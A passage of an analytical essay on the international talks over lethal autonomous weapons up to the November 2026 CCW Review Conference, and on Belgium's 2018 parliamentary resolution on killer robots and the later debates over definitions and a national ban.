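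That counts against De Neve's claim that the technology is too immature. The negotiators could define the weapons by what they do, without knowing what software they will use. However, agreeing on a definition is easier when it has no legal consequences yet. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate accepted the report on the understanding that its elements do not create or alter legal obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as understating the progress made but sufficient as a basis for negotiations.

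Supporters of new rules had also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on LAWS, 78/241, in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second, 79/62, received 166 votes a year later and led to consultations in New York in May 2025. The United States joined Russia in voting against a third in late 2025. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes suggest that a fairly small number of governments are causing the deadlock in Geneva.

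The decisive meeting was the CCW Review Conference of 16 to 21 November 2026. Before it, a coalition of 50 states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to draft a protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, a position very close to what De Neve recommends.

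Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafting through the week. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his commentary is partisan, but his account of the wording is the most detailed:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
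| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped. The states gave themselves two years to elaborate the instrument and left open whether it will be binding. The conference president, Julien Thoeni, said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can merely regulate. At least in his account, the two-tier idea therefore remains, even without the explicit reference to prohibitions.

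De Neve's forecast has proved fairly accurate. States did more concrete work than he thought possible, but they did not commit to a treaty. As he would have expected, tension between the major powers was part of the reason. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also attributed the weak result to the consensus rule and to Russia and the United States wanting more freedom to act. Immaturity seems to have mattered much less, since by the last night the delegates already had a definition and were arguing about whether the rules would bind them.

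His forecast also applies mainly to a treaty that includes the major powers. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a new process outside the CCW. Governments produced the Ottawa Convention this way after the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines. The 100 or so countries that want binding rules could do the same without the consent of Russia or the United States. De Neve would probably still call the result useless, because the countries most likely to field such weapons would not have signed it.

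## Belgium's 2018 resolution on killer robots

On 19 July 2018, the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of the Belgian parliament, adopted a resolution against killer robots, *Resolutie om de inzet van “killer robots” en gewapende drones* (2018). It asks the government to seek a worldwide ban on their use, which De Neve would probably call futile. But the parties that wrote it shared several of his concerns, and a Ministry of Defence official had defended most of his position before parliament seven months earlier.

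### The Greens' proposal

The Greens, then in opposition, proposed the first text. They wanted to ban the research, production, trade and use of fully autonomous weapons. In their proposal, published by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, they argued that these weapons, unlike traditional ones, which remain tools in human hands, could decide for themselves whether lethal force was appropriate.

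The Chamber's defence committee began debating the proposal on 10 May 2017. According to the committee's report, *Voorstel van resolutie om de inzet van “killer robots” en gewapende drones* (Vandenput and Thiery, 2018), the Green member Wouter De Vriendt conceded that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. De Neve says the same, but De Vriendt drew the opposite conclusion. Because the technology to build them existed, he wanted parliament to act before anyone built them, by prohibiting them in Belgian law and having Belgium press for an international prohibition.

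No party defended killer robots, but the governing parties objected that nobody had defined the weapons and that a ban on research would hurt civilian science. Tim Vandenput, a Flemish liberal, pointed out that the internet began as an American defence project in the 1960s. De Vriendt replied that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the development of chemical weapons without harming the chemical industry. That comparison is only partly convincing, because the convention can tie many of its controls to listed chemicals and quantities, and no comparable list exists for image-recognition software.

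### The hearing of 6 December 2017

The committee then heard eight speakers. Nicolas Lange, from the Ministry of Defence's legal department, opposed a ban for reasons very close to De Neve's. He argued that the weapons did not exist and might never exist, that the applicable law was sufficient, and that a person could always be held responsible for what a system did. He added that machines without human control fit badly into military procedures and the chain of command. This view was therefore already official inside Belgian Defence a year before De Neve's slides.

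Lange also described the definition that Belgium had put forward in a working paper for the Geneva talks. In Belgium's view, a fully autonomous weapon would have these features:

- It is autonomous all the way from the decision to the use of lethal force.
- It identifies and aims at a target without any human intervention.
- The relationship of authority between human and machine is unclear when it comes to the intention to use lethal force.
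- Nobody can switch it to remote control or deactivate it.
- People have only limited knowledge of how it behaves.
- It can redefine its own mission.

In the French version of the committee's report, a weapon must meet these conditions, while in the Dutch version they are only points to take into account. If a weapon must meet them all, the definition excludes Harpy, which cannot redefine its mission, and probably every other existing weapon. The definition then comes close to De Neve's idea of "perfect" autonomy, and a ban based on it would not affect any current arsenal.

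Lange's answer on responsibility was weaker. He compared an autonomous weapon to soldiers who break the law while carrying out an order, where both they and their commander may be liable. With an autonomous weapon, there is no soldier to hold liable. He also said that a human would always designate the targets. Four years later, two Red Cross representatives told the same committee that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose or even know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. Their testimony is in the committee's report on a later bill, *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 8 juni 2006* (Ponthier, 2024). Lange's statement is true only if designating a type of target counts as designating the targets.

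Georges Heeren, speaking for the defence industry, also criticised the Greens' definition, which covered weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human intervention. He said that Belgian warships already carried missiles that could do this, and compared the missiles to a police dog released into a riot, which decides for itself whom to bite. The comparison is poor, but the ships were a real problem for the Greens. Jacques Chabot, a French-speaking socialist who supported the Greens' aims, wanted to use the Red Cross definition and still keep the automatic defences on Belgium's frigates.

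Denis Jacqmin, from the peace research institute GRIP, said that a broad definition risks banning existing systems that cause no trouble, while a strict one may ban systems that will never exist and leave other problems unsolved. He suggested regulating by context instead. States could allow autonomous weapons under the sea or in a demilitarised zone, forbid them in cities, and let a machine act only where a human cannot. He also supported De Neve's prediction about armies, saying that several missiles had a fully autonomous mode that soldiers had chosen not to use.

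Bram Vanderborght, a roboticist at the Free University of Brussels (VUB), fully backed a national ban on developing, producing and using the weapons, but he gave the strongest testimony against banning research. He explained that robots combine technologies such as sensors and AI, which serve equally well in driverless cars or delivery drones, so he thought that forbidding research into them made little sense. He also suggested adding "the intention to kill" to the text, so that Belgium could still use autonomous systems to stop terrorists' drones.

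Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher of technology at Delft, also wanted a ban but thought the Greens relied too much on the mere presence of a person in the loop. He said that Petrov, the officer in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, could prevent a disaster because he understood the system and could judge when its behaviour made no sense. He contrasted Petrov with a Tesla driver who was also in the loop but lacked Petrov's meaningful control, and who died after leaving the driving entirely to the autopilot.

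### The majority's shorter text

By May 2018 the Greens had tried to meet the objections with amendments that limited the ban to weapons without meaningful human control over their critical functions. The amendments exempted civilian research and weapons research in which an operator keeps such control, and replaced "research" with "development" in the title. Peter Buysrogge, a Flemish nationalist, asked whether the Greens now accepted research that could lead to killer robots and opposed only their development. De Vriendt had just said that such research was unacceptable if it led to a killer robot, so the amendment had not removed the difficulty.

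On 27 June 2018, Buysrogge, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Voorstel van resolutie om de inzet van “killer robots” en gewapende drones*, put forward a text of their own on behalf of the four governing parties. It made four requests to the government:

1. Take part in international work towards an agreed definition of killer robots.
2. Seek a worldwide ban on the use of killer robots and fully automated armed drones.
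3. Keep killer robots out of Belgian military operations.
4. Support the development and use of robotics for civilian purposes.

On 4 July, the committee decided by 9 votes to 2 to work from the new text. It then adopted the first request unanimously and each of the other three by 9 votes with 4 abstentions. The resolution as a whole passed by 9 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, and the Greens' proposal lapsed.

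In the full Chamber on 19 July, 126 members voted for the resolution and 12 abstained, according to the roll call in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Voorstel van resolutie om de inzet van "killer robots" en gewapende drones*. Those in favour included the Greens Meyrem Almaci and Kristof Calvo, and the socialist Stéphane Crusnière, who had said in committee that the text was a step backwards. They may have preferred a weak resolution to none.

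### What the "ban" covered

The members who adopted the resolution disagreed about what it meant. Alain Top, a Flemish socialist, noted in committee that none of the four requests mentioned a ban on production, research or possession. Hendrik Bogaert, a Christian democrat from the majority, answered that the word "ban" covered production as well as research and development for military purposes.

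Buysrogge argued that a worldwide ban on use obviously included production, and that keeping killer robots out of operations ruled out buying or owning them. Richard Miller, a French-speaking liberal, said the fourth request implied a ban on military development because it supported only civilian robotics. Benoit Hellings, the Greens' lead author, replied that the text would not stop a Belgian company or university from developing such a weapon and selling it to a buyer other than Belgian Defence. The text also did not mention the police.

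Hellings and Top had the better reading. A ban on using a weapon does not automatically forbid making it, which is why the Ottawa Convention lists use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer separately. Bogaert had also undermined his own interpretation moments earlier, when he explained that the majority had written a new text because the committee could not agree on research and development. A text written to avoid that disagreement is unlikely to have settled it in the Greens' favour.

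The day after the committee vote, Miller, Thiéry and Jadin (2018) tabled a separate text on the acquisition, and consequently the possession and use, of LAWS. This suggests that some members of the majority also saw a reason to address these points explicitly. When the Greens later proposed an international treaty in another Belgian Chamber of Representatives document, they said only that the 2018 resolution provided that Belgian Defence would never use killer robots in military operations.

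A resolution of the Chamber is a political request to the government, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Parliament may call a minister to account for ignoring it, but a later majority can ask for something else.

This appears to have happened with armed drones. The resolution's title mentions a ban on Belgian Defence using armed drones, but the worldwide ban it seeks covers only fully automated ones. Belgium later bought SkyGuardian drones, which can carry weapons. In an October 2022 opinion, the army raised no legal or ethical objection to arming them, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium delays decision on arming future drones*.

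The Brussels Times' *Belgium finally agrees to arm its drone fleet* reported that the defence committee eventually approved a resolution to arm the drones while five parties were negotiating the next government. Belga's *Belgian parliament committee approves plan to arm military drones* called this a significant shift in policy. Arming the drones need not contradict the 2018 requests, because a person pilots a SkyGuardian remotely and can decide when it fires, though someone who had read only the title of the 2018 resolution would think Belgium had broken its word.

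Within months of the vote, the Ministry of Defence showed interest in a European ground robot project led by Estonia, according to The Brussels Times' *Ministry of Defence interested in robot project*. Major General Marc Thys wanted an "intelligent mule" to carry soldiers' equipment, which could weigh 30 kilos or more. He acknowledged that this type of machine might also be armed.

### De Neve's warning against haste

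In his slides of December 2018, five months after the vote, De Neve criticised actors who were tempted to legislate before they understood the technology. He did not name the resolution, and the criticism fits other actors equally well. The European Parliament, for example, had called for urgent negotiations on a ban on weapons that lack human control over the use of force in the same month as the Belgian vote, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*. De Neve's view of the Belgian text can only be inferred from his other arguments.

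De Neve would probably have accepted the first and fourth requests. Like the majority, he thinks the debate needs a clearer idea of what an autonomous weapon is, and sees that armies increasingly adopt technology that companies first developed for civilian use.

The second request contradicts De Neve's view that a special treaty would be useless. It also fits his criticism, since it asks the government to seek a ban on weapons that, according to the first request, still need a definition. Miller defended this approach in committee, arguing that without a precise definition, the best thing parliament could do was send Belgian diplomats a short, clear signal.

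If De Neve is right that no army wants a weapon outside its control, an army would give up nothing by accepting the third request. But this again depends on how "killer robot" is defined. The request could cover the automatic defences on Belgium's own frigates if the term means any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. If it means a weapon that can redefine its mission, Belgium has promised not to use a weapon that it could not buy anyway.

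De Neve's warning is fair against a detailed law, which might forbid harmless systems and miss dangerous ones, but it has less force against a resolution that starts by asking for a definition. Santoni de Sio had also given the committee a good reason not to wait: a state can lift a ban if the technology proves safe, but people will use a weapon once it exists. De Neve does not say how much understanding would be enough, so his warning against acting too early is not much help in deciding when to act. In 2025 he was still citing the immaturity of the technology as an obstacle to rules.

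### From a resolution to a bill

Some members wanted to turn the political request into law. The defence committee rejected a first bill to ban killer robots before the 2019 elections. Kris Verduyckt, a Flemish socialist, then introduced another that would add autonomous weapons to Belgium's list of prohibited weapons, alongside anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Ponthier reported that Verduyckt called the 2018 resolution a good basis for discussing it.

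Verduyckt said the bill concerned only offensive weapons aimed at people, and defined a killer robot as a weapon that worked without meaningful human control. This would exempt the frigates' defences, but it might also exempt Harpy, even though its explosion can kill the people operating the radar. He and his colleagues amended the definitions to bring them closer to those of the Red Cross. They also removed the word "lethal".

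Buysrogge, the 2018 resolution's lead author, opposed the bill. He argued that it was often very hard to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, and that Belgium now needed to invest in autonomous defences, such as automatic air defence, to save lives. Both points are reasonable. But in 2024 he also objected that a binding ban might hold back development, although he had assured the committee in 2018 that a ban on use naturally included production. He still wanted Belgium to take a leading role internationally.

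Hellings had criticised this combination in advance, comparing it to Belgium discussing a ban on nuclear weapons while hosting them. He thought a country should adopt a ban itself before asking others for one. A Belgian ban would have no effect on Russia or the United States, as De Neve might point out, but it could stop a Belgian company from supplying them, which the 2018 resolution could not.

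The committee went through the bill on 17 April 2024 and approved its main provisions by 9 votes to 4. Bogaert supported it this time and asked colleagues to distinguish between weapons that target people and those that target equipment. Darya Safai, from Buysrogge's party, then requested a second reading. This left the committee very little time before the federal elections on 9 June, and the April vote did not by itself make the bill law.

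### Belgium in Geneva

Belgium had more influence on the international talks than on its own law. It was chairing the GGE in 2021, when the committee began discussing Verduyckt's bill. By 2025 its negotiators supported the two-tier approach and insisted on meaningful human control, a clear change from 2017, when Lange testified that existing law was enough. The resolution may have contributed to this change, but so may the ICRC's May 2021 call for binding rules, which the Belgian Red Cross regularly pressed on the Belgian authorities.

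The first of the four requests has progressed the most, since the text the GGE agreed in September 2026 contains a definition of LAWS. The second has not been met, because the Review Conference in November did not commit states to a binding ban. Belgium's two-tier position also would not ban every weapon that meets the GGE's definition. It is compatible with the 2018 resolution only if "killer robots" means the weapons in the prohibited tier, and the resolution left the meaning of that term to the diplomats.
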